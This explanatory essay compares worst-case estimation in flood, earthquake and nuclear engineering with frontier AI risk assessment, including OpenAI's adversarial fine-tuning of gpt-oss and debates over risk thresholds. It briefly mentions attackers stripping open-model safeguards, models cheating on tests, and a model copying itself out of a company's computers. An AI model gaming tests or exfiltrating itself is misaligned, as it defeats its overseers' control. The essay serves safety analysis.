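- The storm catalogues have gaps that nobody can describe. Investigators looked closely at a 1935 Texas storm because people had died and at Smethport because of damage to the railways. Storms over sparsely populated country were more likely to escape notice, and surveys became less common as the federal dam-building programme wound down.
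- The moisture correction is probably too small for short storms. It assumes that rain increases in proportion to moisture, but recent research suggests that for the most extreme single hours it rises 1.5 to 2 times as fast. Ten percent more moisture would then bring 15 to 20 percent more rain.
- The climate is warming. Air can hold about 7 percent more water vapour for each degree Celsius, so the National Academies suggest multiplying today's PMP by 1.07 for each degree of future warming until better models are available. With two degrees of warming, the 600 mm in the earlier example becomes 600 × 1.07² ≈ 687 mm.

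The committee recommended redefining the PMP as the depth of rain with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" at a given place, for a given duration, area and climate period. It left federal and state agencies to decide how low the probability should be. In the long run, it wants to replace the collection of old storms with very large numbers of storms simulated in detailed climate models, which would allow a proper estimate of the uncertainty. If agencies adopt the definition, the PMP will keep its name but become a point far along a hazard curve instead of a ceiling.

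### What NOAA and dam regulators have done since

Progress on updating the estimates has been slow. The U.S. Code's *Improving probable maximum precipitation estimates* requires the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to plan to update its estimates of probable maximum precipitation (PMP) within six years of the report, by 2030, and at least every ten years after that. NOAA began early in 2026 with a public library of ten extreme storms. *Learning from the past*, NOAA's announcement of the library, still described the PMP as the maximum amount of rain that could fall in an area.

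Mahoney (2026), who leads the work, reports in *Project Updates* that the library had grown to 40 storms by October. NOAA expects the first of its long, detailed climate simulations to be complete by about mid-2027. The agency is still drafting plans for a working group whose tasks will include developing the definition. The project's main funding was due to run out in September 2026, and at the end of 2025 Mahoney did not know what would replace it.

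Dam owners have started to work out what replacing an upper limit with a probability would mean for them. In *Probable Maximums Should Probably Have Rare Probabilities*, Kinder and Margo (2025) told a conference of dam safety officials that this change alone would have significant implications for their decisions. Under the old definition, an owner whose dam could pass the probable maximum flood could say that it would withstand the worst possible flood, but under the new one somebody has to decide what chance of failure is acceptable.

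Some organizations had changed their approach before the report came out. The large federal dam agencies already weigh probabilities and consequences alongside the PMP. In 2019 the American Nuclear Society replaced the PMP with a probabilistic assessment as its standard for design floods at nuclear sites. Colorado still uses the PMP but allows for warming, and the engineers enlarging its Gross Reservoir added 7 percent to the design rainfall.

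### Pushing an AI model as far as an attacker could

The nearest AI counterpart is an attempt to measure the most that a model could ever be made to do. This matters most for *open-weight* models, which developers publish for anyone to download and modify. A developer can't recall such a model or add safeguards after a bad result, so it can't rely on testing again before the danger arrives and needs to know the worst before release.

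In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the attacker, using OpenAI's best training methods to make the model as capable as they could in each field. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't have built a comparable model from scratch.

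OpenAI compared the result with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3. The comparison with o3 mattered most because OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its High threshold, so a model weaker than o3 should fall short too.

In biology the extra training helped. The modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main tests, did worse on the other three, and roughly matched it on a set of outside tests. It was generally slightly better than the other open models but still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity the training made little difference. None of the models completed a simulated attack on a network without hints, mostly because of general failings such as poor time management or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues concluded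 that release would add a small amount of biological risk without substantially advancing what was possible. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests, and the company released the model.

METR (2025) reviewed the methods under a non-disclosure agreement before release and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI said it had adopted. METR noted that o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests, so much depended on the fourth, which covered mistakes in laboratory procedures. It also asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but didn't reveal them. Outsiders therefore know roughly where gpt-oss stood relative to o3, but not how close o3 was to those thresholds.

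The study resembles moisture maximisation (the parallel is the author's). Meteorologists take a real storm and raise one ingredient, moisture, to its highest plausible value. Wallace and colleagues took a real model and did the same with the attacker's effort. The two cases differ because the storm of 1942 is over, while people can keep finding better ways to use a model for years after they download it.

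OpenAI also did not test the strongest attacker imaginable. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and publishes the result, a case that OpenAI had ruled out of scope. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve three-quarters of them. That would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, but perhaps not someone searching public code for flaws in private. The study probably gave the best estimate available in 2025 of what a well-funded attacker could do with gpt-oss, and it was a far better basis for a decision than testing whether the unmodified model refuses dangerous requests. But it did not establish a limit, because it measured only the highest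 capability reached under its stated assumptions.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, calls worst-case testing of this kind a necessary step before an open-weight release. It recommends a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones, because the developer can't block or monitor users after release. It also describes a more gradual release, used for GLM-5.3, in which selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings and access widened in stages before the weights became public.

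### Why one model's ceiling says nothing about the next

A fault stays much the same length for thousands of years, so a correct measurement remains useful for assessing future earthquakes on it. The result for gpt-oss depends on that model's size, training data and design, all of which a developer can change in the next model. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models could reach the High threshold if progress continues at a similar pace. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest a model whenever its training data, design or available tools change materially.

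Judging each release against the models already available can also hide a growing risk, because each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last and so look acceptable. If each release were 5 percent more capable than the last, capability would double after fifteen releases, though no single step looked alarming. Both groups make this point, and Wallace and colleagues say developers should consider the absolute risk as well as the increase.

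### Do computing power and data set a limit?

A ceiling on AI would have to hold for every model, not just one. Physics provides some limits of this kind. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. This limit is real but far too high to plan around, as is the limit that the total water in the atmosphere places on rainfall.

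Scarce resources might limit AI systems sooner. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that, if trends continued, developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Running out would limit one way of improving models. But the estimate is weak evidence about the most dangerous model anyone could build, because developers can also generate training data, as OpenAI did for part of its worst-case study, and can learn to get more from the data they have.

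The cost of computing also limits attackers, since the largest open models are expensive to modify and run. Tse and colleagues explain that this gives less protection than it seems to, because a well-funded group can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result, which people who could not have afforded the work can then download.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more promising, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted attackers much better than models patched afterwards. But a user can still supply the missing information or give the model a search tool to find it. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data used for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues saw no clear effect on its biology scores. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because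 halving the data is much less drastic than removing it.

### Limits on harm

It may be easier to limit what people can do with a capable model than to limit the model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue along these lines in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), distinguishing an AI system's capability from its power to change the world. A biological weapon needs materials, equipment and laboratory work as well as knowledge. One of the societal defences Tse and colleagues list is requiring companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check each order for dangerous sequences. The check works the same way whichever model the customer consulted, so it doesn't go out of date when a new model is released.

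These barriers can also be bypassed or weakened. A check on DNA orders does little if the buyer can find a supplier that skips it, and automated laboratories that take instructions over the internet could reduce the need for skilled laboratory workers. An evaluator who relies on a physical step therefore has to keep checking whether it is still difficult. Some threats involve hardly any physical steps. An attack on a hospital's computers needs no laboratory or delivery of materials, and a model that can write the software for the attack may also be able to carry it out.

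## The case for probabilities instead of a ceiling

If agencies redefine probable maximum precipitation as the National Academies recommend, dam engineers will adopt an approach that earthquake engineers have had since 1968. Society, usually through a regulator, decides what yearly chance of a worse event it can tolerate, and the event with that annual exceedance probability becomes the design-basis event. Supporters of this approach don't declare any size of event impossible by convention.

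Regulators have chosen very different probabilities. For earthquakes, a common choice is the level of shaking that has a 10 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years, a return period of 475 years. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from industries with more at stake. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

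The engineer Allin Cornell introduced the approach in *Engineering Seismic Risk Analysis* (1968). He complained that seismologists were giving engineers "ill-defined single numbers" such as the "maximum credible" intensity. A seismologist who has to supply one number must also decide how cautious to be, and will probably be more cautious for a more important building. Cornell thought that decision belonged to the engineer, who knows what extra strength costs. The engineer also can't work out from a single number how quickly the risk falls as the design gets stronger. For a site in Turkey, Cornell calculated that designing for shaking about 0.7 points higher on the twelve-point Mercalli scale would halve the yearly chance of shaking that exceeds the design level.

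### From faults to a hazard curve

Cornell's method is now called probabilistic seismic hazard analysis. It goes roughly like this:

1. Seismologists identify every fault or area that could produce an earthquake strong enough to matter at the site.
2. For each of these sources, they estimate how many earthquakes above some minimum size occur in a year.
3. They estimate what share of those earthquakes will have each magnitude, and how far from the site they will start.
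4. They use a formula fitted to past earthquakes to estimate how hard the site would shake for each magnitude and distance.
5. They add everything up to get the yearly rate of shaking above a chosen level. Repeating the sum for many levels gives the hazard curve.

In symbols, the sum is the *hazard integral*:

λ(*Y* > *y*) = Σᵢ νᵢ ∫∫ P(*Y* > *y* | *m*, *r*) *f*ᵢ(*m*) *f*ᵢ(*r*) d*m* d*r*

Here λ is the yearly rate at which the shaking *Y* exceeds the level *y*, and νᵢ is the yearly number of earthquakes on source *i*. The two *f* terms describe how likely each magnitude *m* and distance *r* is, and P is the chance that an earthquake of that magnitude and distance shakes the site harder than *y*. In 1968 Cornell treated the shaking as fixed once the magnitude and distance were known. Engineers now include the scatter in shaking, because two similar earthquakes can shake the same site quite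 differently.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a single fault produces one earthquake every ten years. Nine in ten are moderate and have a 1 percent chance of exceeding what a building can stand, while one in ten is large and has a 30 percent chance. The yearly rate of earthquakes that exceed the building's limit is 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30) = 0.0039, or once in about 256 years. Large earthquakes account for about three-quarters of that rate.

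Cornell assumed that earthquakes arrive independently at a constant average rate, so the chance of at least one exceedance in *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). He knew this was a simplification. The assumption ignores aftershocks and doesn't fit the theory that a fault needs time to build up strain after it breaks. Analysts mostly still use it. Wong (2013), in *How big, how bad, how often*, explains that the result describes any 50-year period, not the next 50 years.

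The method can also assign risk to a source with no recorded events. In another of Cornell's examples, an imaginary site lies near two faults. The closer one has no recorded earthquakes, but its geology resembles that of the other, so the engineer gives it the same rate of earthquakes per kilometre. By Cornell's figures, the closer fault accounts for about 40 percent of the yearly chance of exceeding a given peak acceleration. Leaving it out would lower the 200-year design acceleration by more than a fifth.

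### The Gutenberg–Richter law

Seismologists use small earthquakes to estimate how often large ones occur. According to the *Gutenberg–Richter law*, the number of earthquakes of magnitude *m* or more in a region is

*N*(≥*m*) = 10^(*a* − *bm*)

The constant *a* describes how active the region is, and *b* how quickly earthquakes become rarer with size. If *b* = 1, earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more are ten times as rare as those of magnitude 5 or more. Analysts can then use a few decades of small earthquakes to help estimate how often a large one would occur, even if nobody has recorded one that size, as long as the law still holds there. It doesn't always hold near faults, and analysts who suspect this may use a different equation for them.

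As written, the law has no upper limit. Cornell used it in that form, though he allowed that magnitudes might be bounded and pointed out that there were too few large earthquakes to confirm any assumption about them. Analysts who believe in a limit use a truncated form:

*N*(≥*m*) = *N*₀ × [10^(−*b*(*m* − *m*₀)) − 10^(−*b*(*M*max − *m*₀))] / [1 − 10^(−*b*(*M*max − *m*₀))]

*N*₀ is the yearly rate of earthquakes at or above a minimum magnitude *m*₀, and *M*max is the largest magnitude possible. The subtraction brings the rate down to zero at *M*max, and the division keeps the total at *N*₀. A probabilistic analysis can therefore include a ceiling, and analysts who aren't sure where it lies, as is usual when the record is short, don't have to settle on one value.

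### A logic tree for an invented coast

A hypothetical coast has *b* = 1 and one earthquake of magnitude 7 or more every ten years. Its planners want to know how often to expect magnitude 8.5 or more. Their seismologists disagree about the largest earthquake possible, so they build a *logic tree* with a branch for each opinion and weight each branch by how strongly they believe it.

On the 9.0 branch, the truncated formula gives a rate of 0.1 × (10^(−1.5) − 10^(−2)) / (1 − 10^(−2)) = 0.1 × 0.0216 / 0.99 ≈ 0.00218. The same formula applies to the other branches, except the 8.3 branch, where the rate is zero because 8.5 is above its limit.

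| Largest possible magnitude | Weight | Yearly rate of magnitude 8.5 or more | Weight × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 9.0 | 0.3 | 0.00218 | 0.000655 |
| 9.5 | 0.1 | 0.00286 | 0.000286 |
| Weighted mean | | | 0.000941 |

The mean is about 0.00094, or one such earthquake in 1,060 years. The median is zero because more than half the weight is on the 8.3 branch, which rules out such an earthquake. All of the hazard comes from the other branches, which together hold less than half the weight. Planners who asked only for the most widely held opinion, or for the median, would conclude that the earthquake can't happen.

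The planners can now choose a tolerable probability and read off the earthquake to design for. The last column shows the result if they kept only the majority's branch.

| Tolerable chance per year | Design magnitude, all branches | Design magnitude, 8.3 branch only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 475 | 8.27 | 8.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.48 | 8.22 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.97 | 8.29 |

The disagreement hardly matters at an annual probability of 1 in 475. But at 1 in 10,000, the kind of figure nuclear engineers use, the larger design earthquake releases about ten times as much energy as the smaller one. Opinions that few experts hold affect the answer more when designers plan for rarer events.

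Something similar happened in the United States around 1990, when two organisations separately assessed the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern states. Cornell found in 1992 that their median hazard curves were broadly similar, as *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) recounts. But one organisation had allowed for a much wider range of opinion, and its mean hazard was significantly higher. *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Zanetti, 2023) notes that engineers now normally use the mean. Some use a high percentile instead. On the invented coast, the 84th percentile is the rate on the 9.0 branch, about one earthquake in 460 years.

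Leaving a branch out of a logic tree gives it a weight of zero. With the 9.5 branch included, an earthquake of magnitude 9.2 or more has a mean rate of about 1 in 32,000 years. Without it, the rate is zero, and the output doesn't show that a branch is missing. Bommer and Scherbaum questioned in 2008 whether the branches of real logic trees ever cover all the possibilities, as the arithmetic requires. Wong defends the method by arguing that when an analysis misses an extreme earthquake, the inputs are at fault because the analysts left out interpretations that the evidence could support. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it is less reassuring to someone who has to rely on a finished tree and can't tell what its makers failed to think of.

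### What chance and lack of knowledge do to the curve

Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty about the invented coast enter the calculation in different places. Aleatory uncertainty covers whether the next large earthquake comes this year or in thirty years, and whether it is a 7.2 or an 8.1. Each branch already allows for this, since the hazard integral adds up every size and distance according to its probability to give a single curve. Epistemic uncertainty is about which branch is right, and it produces several curves instead of one. If the planners could watch the coast for a hundred thousand years, the earthquakes would follow one curve, not the average of the three.

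Flood estimates have the same problem. Marzocchi and Montanari (2026), writing with a large Italian task force on natural hazards, fitted four standard statistical curves to the yearly peak flows of the Kamp River in Austria from 1951 to 2021. On average, the four curves put the flow with a 1 in 500 chance of being exceeded in any year at 347 cubic metres a second. But four similar estimates could produce the same average as four very different ones. Marzocchi and Montanari object that engineers usually publish the average and discard the spread, which is the only part that shows how uncertain the estimate is. If an official hears that a disaster has a 15 percent chance, it matters whether that figure is a well-measured frequency or a compromise between estimates of 1 percent and 40 percent.

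Aldama-Bustos and Douglas report that even in the most thorough studies, the 84th-percentile estimate of peak acceleration is typically about two and a half times the 16th-percentile estimate. They compared thirty studies, nearly all for nuclear sites, and unexpectedly found that this spread was about the same whether the return period was 475 years or 100,000. The logic trees probably leave out some of the doubt about very rare events, since seismologists are unlikely to know as much about 100,000-year shaking as about 475-year shaking.

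### Whether the distinction matters

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. On this definition, the label depends on the model and can change. Seismologists, for example, treat the way a fault will break as chance, but better instruments might let future seismologists predict some of it. Marzocchi and Montanari agree that the distinction has a strict meaning only relative to a model. Some statisticians go further and hold that all uncertainty is lack of knowledge.

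The chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8.5 or more on the invented coast next year is about 0.00094, whether the uncertainty comes from pure chance or from seismologists' disagreement. But the source of the uncertainty matters for deciding what to do next. If it were all chance, more research would be useless. Because some of it is disagreement, geologists could reduce it by looking for sand that ancient tsunamis left inland. If they found enough to rule out the 8.3 branch, the estimated rate would rise to about 1 in 425 years. If they could somehow rule out the other two branches instead, it would fall to zero.

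Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen think another effect is more important, which is that lack of knowledge can link events that look independent. Imagine ten such coasts, far apart, whose planners all rely on the same disputed theory about the largest possible earthquake. Treating each coast's 0.00094 as independent gives a 7 percent chance of three or more of these earthquakes in a century. But if the theory is wrong, it is wrong for all ten coasts, and working through the branches with that in mind gives 17 percent. The average number of earthquakes is the same, but a century with three or more is over twice as likely.

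### When every model is wrong

A logic tree covers only the doubts that somebody has thought of. The truth may lie outside the whole set of models, in which case no choice of weights would be right. Marzocchi and Jordan (2014) call this an *ontological error* and argue, in *Testing for ontological errors in probabilistic forecasting models of natural systems*, that scientists can test for it.

The test starts with an event that either happens or doesn't in each trial, such as shaking above a certain level at a site in a given year. If scientists are willing to treat the years as interchangeable, the event has some unknown long-run frequency. The models and their weights give a range of plausible values for that frequency. If the observations would be very improbable across the whole range, scientists should reject the entire set of models. On the invented coast, four earthquakes of magnitude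 8.5 or more in 200 years would have only about a 0.3 percent chance even on the 9.5 branch. Scientists should then look for a new theory, because shifting more weight to that branch wouldn't be enough.

The test is hard to apply because it needs data that are independent of the models. Models adjusted to fit the record will pass a test against the same record. Seismologists can collect data faster by pooling many sites that are far enough apart. But pooling doesn't work around a single volcano, because one eruption can bury every site at once. Marzocchi, Selva and Jordan (2021), in *A unified probabilistic framework for volcanic hazard and eruption forecasting*, knew of no volcanic hazard model that met all the conditions for the test.

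Comparing models can sometimes show that their uncertainty ranges are too narrow, even without new data. Marzocchi and colleagues describe five versions of an ash-fall model for Campi Flegrei, the volcano beside Naples. Each version gave a range for the probability that an eruption would drop more than 300 kilograms of ash per square metre on a particular spot. The ranges were inconsistent, so at least some had to be too narrow, but someone who had seen only one version would have had no reason to suspect this.

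### The two uncertainties in an AI test

AI evaluators face both kinds of uncertainty, though applying the distinction to them is the author's own idea. Suppose a model attempts a hacking challenge 100 times and succeeds 30 times. If the attempts are independent, its underlying success rate is probably between 21 and 39 percent. After 10,000 attempts with the same success rate, the range would narrow to about 29 to 31 percent. The variation between attempts is aleatory uncertainty, but even here the label depends on how the system is described. Much of the variation comes from the random way the model picks its words, and an evaluator could remove most of it by fixing the random numbers.

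No number of repetitions will show whether the challenge resembles a real attack, whether the evaluators got the best out of the model, or whether the next model will continue the trend. These doubts are epistemic. Suppose the evaluators think a success rate of 60 percent would be dangerous, and they draw up a small logic tree for capability elicitation:

- With weight 0.7, they have already seen nearly everything the model can do, and its success rate is 30 percent.
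- With weight 0.2, better prompting and tools would raise the rate to 50 percent.
- With weight 0.1, a skilled attacker could get 80 percent.

The mean is 39 percent, well below the danger level, and the error bar from 10,000 attempts is tiny. There is still a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous. More attempts with the same method won't change that, but a few weeks of serious work on elicitation might. The error bar on a published score usually covers only run-to-run variation, so a very precise score can still understate what the model can do.

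The linking effect is also stronger for AI than for earthquakes. Millions of people may use copies of one model, and if the evaluators have missed a dangerous ability, every copy has it. A developer therefore can't treat the outcomes for different users as independent.

Testing for ontological error is harder. A developer could record in advance the probability that its next model will pass each of a hundred tests, then compare these forecasts with the results. Enough surprises would show that its whole understanding of progress was wrong. But this only checks forecasts of ability. We have no series of trials to count for catastrophes, and successive models differ so much that treating them as interchangeable would be hard to justify.

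### Risk thresholds for AI

In 2024 Koessler and colleagues asked whether AI companies should state how much risk they will accept, as nuclear regulators do. A *risk threshold* limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might limit how many percentage points a new system can add to the chance of a cyberattack that costs a given amount. A capability threshold doesn't specify how much danger a model's abilities create.

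Koessler and colleagues thought risk thresholds were better in principle but worse in practice. If a company sets its limit before it sees the results, its managers will find it harder to persuade themselves afterwards that the risk is fine. A limit defined in terms of harm also lets the company change its safeguards as it learns, instead of committing to them early. But nobody could estimate AI risks reliably, and a company under pressure might produce whatever estimate got it under the limit. Somebody would also have to decide how much danger the benefits of AI are worth, and Koessler and colleagues thought regulators had the best claim to do so.

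They recommended a compromise in which companies use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. Suppose, as an invented example, that society will accept an added chance of 1 in 10,000 a year of a biological attack that kills thousands, and analysts think about 20 groups a year would try. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than 5 in a million, since 20 × 0.000005 = 0.0001. Evaluators look for the level of ability at which a model would give that much help and set the capability threshold there. If the number of groups is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the result. But critics can see that number and dispute it, which they can't do when a company chooses a threshold by feel.

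Companies have mostly adopted only the capability half of this. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the agreement let them define these by model capabilities, estimates of risk or other means. OpenAI's framework specifies a severity threshold for harm but no maximum yearly probability, and Anthropic weighs benefits against risks without a numerical limit. The European code of practice asks companies to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but allows them to do so in words instead of numbers.

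xAI did publish numbers in August 2025. Its framework required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, for instance. But that is a limit on behaviour in a test, and xAI did not say what chance of disaster it corresponds to. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), setting risk criteria and deciding what risk is acceptable are both still on the list of unsettled matters. Some researchers have begun to build quantitative models of AI risk, but no major developer has publicly tied its release decisions to a yearly probability of catastrophe.

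### Numbers that look more exact than they are

The usual complaint about this method is that it presents guesses as measurements. The mean rate for the invented coast was 1 in 1,060 years. It would have been about 1 in 1,450 if the seismologists had chosen weights of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, and about 1 in 690 with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Nobody could say which set was correct, so the result is better stated as "somewhere around a thousand years, if we have the right branches".

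Zanetti makes this criticism of real hazard studies. Experts often give only a verbal opinion of each model, and an analyst turns it into a number, somewhat arbitrarily. If people can't give a precise probability for an earthquake, Zanetti sees no reason to expect precise weights from them either. He would rather have experts state ranges and how confident they are in each. On the invented coast, they might have moderate confidence that the rate is below 0.0022 and high confidence that it is below 0.003. A warehouse owner could use the narrower range, while someone building a reactor would need the high-confidence one. This seems an improvement, though someone still has to decide how much confidence to require for a reactor.

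Even a good analysis goes out of date. Wong says American results are stable for one or two decades at best, and the national hazard maps changed by as much as 20 to 30 percent between 2002 and 2008. The complaint is stronger for AI. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that aviation's one-in-a-billion standard can't serve as a target for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems' aims acceptable to people. Alignment researchers lack the long accident records, well-understood kinds of failure and slowly changing conditions that aviation regulators have. He would instead require stronger evidence for a safety claim when a failure would be worse and less reversible.

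Supporters of probabilities can answer that setting a cap also assigns a probability, zero, to everything above it. Planners who stop at magnitude 8.3 act as though a larger earthquake can't happen, although their own seismologists put 40 percent weight on one being possible. A developer who plans only for today's capabilities does the same with every threat above the cap until the next test. Zero is a more precise figure than 1 in 1,060, but the evidence supports it less well.

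A developer might object that it doesn't believe the probability is zero, only that protection isn't worth the cost yet. That is a good reason, but it rests on a judgement about how likely the threat is and how much harm it would do, and a cap lets the developer make that judgement without writing it down. This answers anyone who rejects rough probabilities for being rough, but it doesn't show that the rough probabilities are any good.

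Earthquake engineers can use the Gutenberg–Richter law to estimate the frequency of large earthquakes from thousands of small ones, so most of a hazard curve rests on data and the experts' weights matter mainly for the rarest, largest earthquakes. Nobody has found a comparable law for AI (the comparison is the author's). Without one, developers can't calculate a rate of catastrophes from a thousand minor incidents, such as models cheating on tests or helping with petty fraud. A logic tree for an AI catastrophe would therefore depend almost entirely on the experts' weights.

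## The case for not relying on any chosen worst case

Supporters of the fourth view expect that whatever event the designers choose, a larger one will eventually happen, or a kind that nobody considered. They don't think better experts would solve this problem. The expectation of a larger event follows almost from arithmetic. Suppose the owners of 50 nuclear plants build for a flood with an annual exceedance probability of 1 in 10,000, and they estimate it perfectly. If the sites are independent, the chance that at least one plant meets a larger flood within 60 years is 1 − 0.9999^3000 ≈ 26 percent. New Orleans is an example of an event of a kind nobody considered, since four of its floodwalls gave way to water lower than the designers had planned for.

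These people therefore care most about what happens after a system exceeds its limit. A dam that can survive several hours of water pouring over it may be safer than a slightly taller one that collapses as soon as the water reaches the top.

Nuclear engineers call their version of this idea *defence in depth*. They build several layers of protection so that when one fails, another may still prevent a disaster. If three independent layers each fail once in 100 times, all three fail together once in a million times. But if a single flood can knock out all three, they protect against that flood no better than one layer would.

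### Portable pumps and an unnamed accident

In July 2011, four months after a tsunami cut off most of the power at Fukushima Daiichi, a task force advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to strengthen defence in depth with explicit requirements for events beyond those plants were designed to withstand. According to the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), the agency ordered every American plant in March 2012 to prepare to keep its fuel cool indefinitely without its permanently installed alternating-current power. It also required reliable water-level gauges for the pools that hold used fuel.

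Plants respond in three stages. Operators start with batteries and other installed equipment, then connect portable pumps and generators kept on site, which the industry calls FLEX. Finally, they bring in shared equipment from industry depots in Memphis and Phoenix. The industry aims to get it to any plant within 24 hours.

The rule's best feature is that planners must assume the plant has lost all AC power and its normal means of removing heat, without having to decide what caused the loss (eCFR, *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, current text). A portable pump can therefore help in an accident that nobody has described.

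The NRC put the one-time cost of the 2019 rule at about $7.2 million for the whole industry. That figure leaves out most of the expense, because the owners had already done nearly all the work under the 2012 orders. The value of the equipment is harder to measure, since it matters only in accidents that almost never happen. In a letter to the Senate (NRC, 2019), Jeff Baran, then one of the five commissioners, wrote that there was "broad agreement" that the equipment was the most significant safety improvement since Fukushima.

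### Europe's search for cliff edges

A *cliff edge* is a point where a slightly larger event causes a much larger loss. For example, a plant might have a 10-metre seawall and all its generators on low ground just behind it. A 9.9-metre flood does no damage, but a 10.1-metre flood could stop all the cooling. If the owner moves one generator and its switchgear up a hill, a 10.1-metre flood would still be very expensive, but the plant would keep some cooling even with the same wall.

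After 2011, European regulators looked for the points at which nuclear plants would fail. Their *stress tests* covered about 147 reactors in 17 countries, according to World Nuclear News' *Stress tests on the home straight*. Operators worked out how large an earthquake or flood each plant could survive, including events larger than it was designed for. They then assumed that the plant lost its sources of power and cooling one after another, however unlikely that was, and estimated how long they would have before the fuel was damaged. National regulators checked the results and reviewed each other's reports. The Stress Test Peer Review Board's *Stress tests performed on European nuclear power plants* (2012) calls this the first multilateral exercise of its kind.

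A cliff edge depends on how a plant is built, so operators can find it without knowing how often large floods occur. This makes the method useful when the record is short. It also doesn't take an especially large effort. *The European stress tests*, from the German environment ministry (BMU), puts the total at more than 500 person-years, or about three and a half per reactor.

The stress tests had uneven results. The European regulators' group, ENSREG (2012), found significant differences between countries and difficulties in assessing margins and cliff edges beyond the design basis. Greenpeace's *Critical Review of EU Stress Test* (2012) objected that not all operators had reassessed the hazards at their sites with current methods. This makes it harder to judge whether a plant is dangerously close to a cliff edge, though it doesn't change where the edge is. Acting on the findings also took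 years. The French regulator, ASN, ordered improvements in June 2012, and its *Closure Report of the Stress Tests NACP* (2020) came out more than eight years later.

### How big a flood must the backup survive?

A portable pump is no use if the flood that disables the plant also ruins the pump. Somebody therefore still has to choose a worst case, the largest flood that the pump's storage building must withstand. The American rule requires owners to protect the equipment only against events as large as those in the plant's original design basis.

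NRC staff had drafted a stricter rule. After 2012, plant owners recalculated their flood and earthquake hazards with modern methods, and the draft would have required them to protect the equipment against the new estimates. Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events* reports that the commissioners removed this requirement in a 3–2 vote in January 2019. *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the decision, says that roughly two-thirds of American plants face flood hazards greater than they were designed for.

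The majority held that adequate protection didn't require more than the design basis, and that the NRC could order changes at individual plants where necessary. Baran called the decision a "complete U-turn". He also objected that the final rule had dropped requirements for drills, staffing and communications.

An invented example shows why storage matters. Suppose the chance of a flood above the design basis is 1 in 1,000 a year, and any such flood disables the plant's own power. The portable equipment fails one time in ten even when it stays dry.

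- If every flood above the design basis also ruins the portable equipment, floods stop the cooling once in 1,000 years on average, just as they would if the owner had bought nothing.
- If the owner stores it high enough to survive all but the 1-in-10,000 flood, the yearly chance is 0.0001 + 0.0009 × 0.1 = 0.00019, or about 1 in 5,300.

Baran's argument seems better, at least for plants whose recalculated floods exceed the old design basis. In the majority's defence, the equipment still helps if something other than a flood cuts the power, and owners may protect it better than the rule requires.

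French regulators went further and required a small "hardened core" of equipment to survive an earthquake about 50 percent stronger than the one the plant was designed for, and with a return period of about 20,000 years. That is also a chosen worst case, but protecting a few generators and pumps against a very rare earthquake costs far less than rebuilding the whole plant to the same standard. This is probably the best reply to the objection that backups have design limits too.

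### The argument for resilience in AI policy

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes a similar case about AI companies. "Predict-then-act" policies depend on accurate forecasts. People may disagree about the forecast and never agree on what to do, or they may act on it confidently and have no plan if it turns out to be wrong. Mengesha would rather test each strategy against hundreds of possible futures to find out where it fails, which is similar to a stress test.

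Even very good prevention fails if people try to get past it often enough. If safeguards stop 99 percent of serious attempts to cause harm, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Yet Mengesha finds that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention. For instance, they don't explain what would happen if a model copied itself out of a company's computers but then failed to improve itself.

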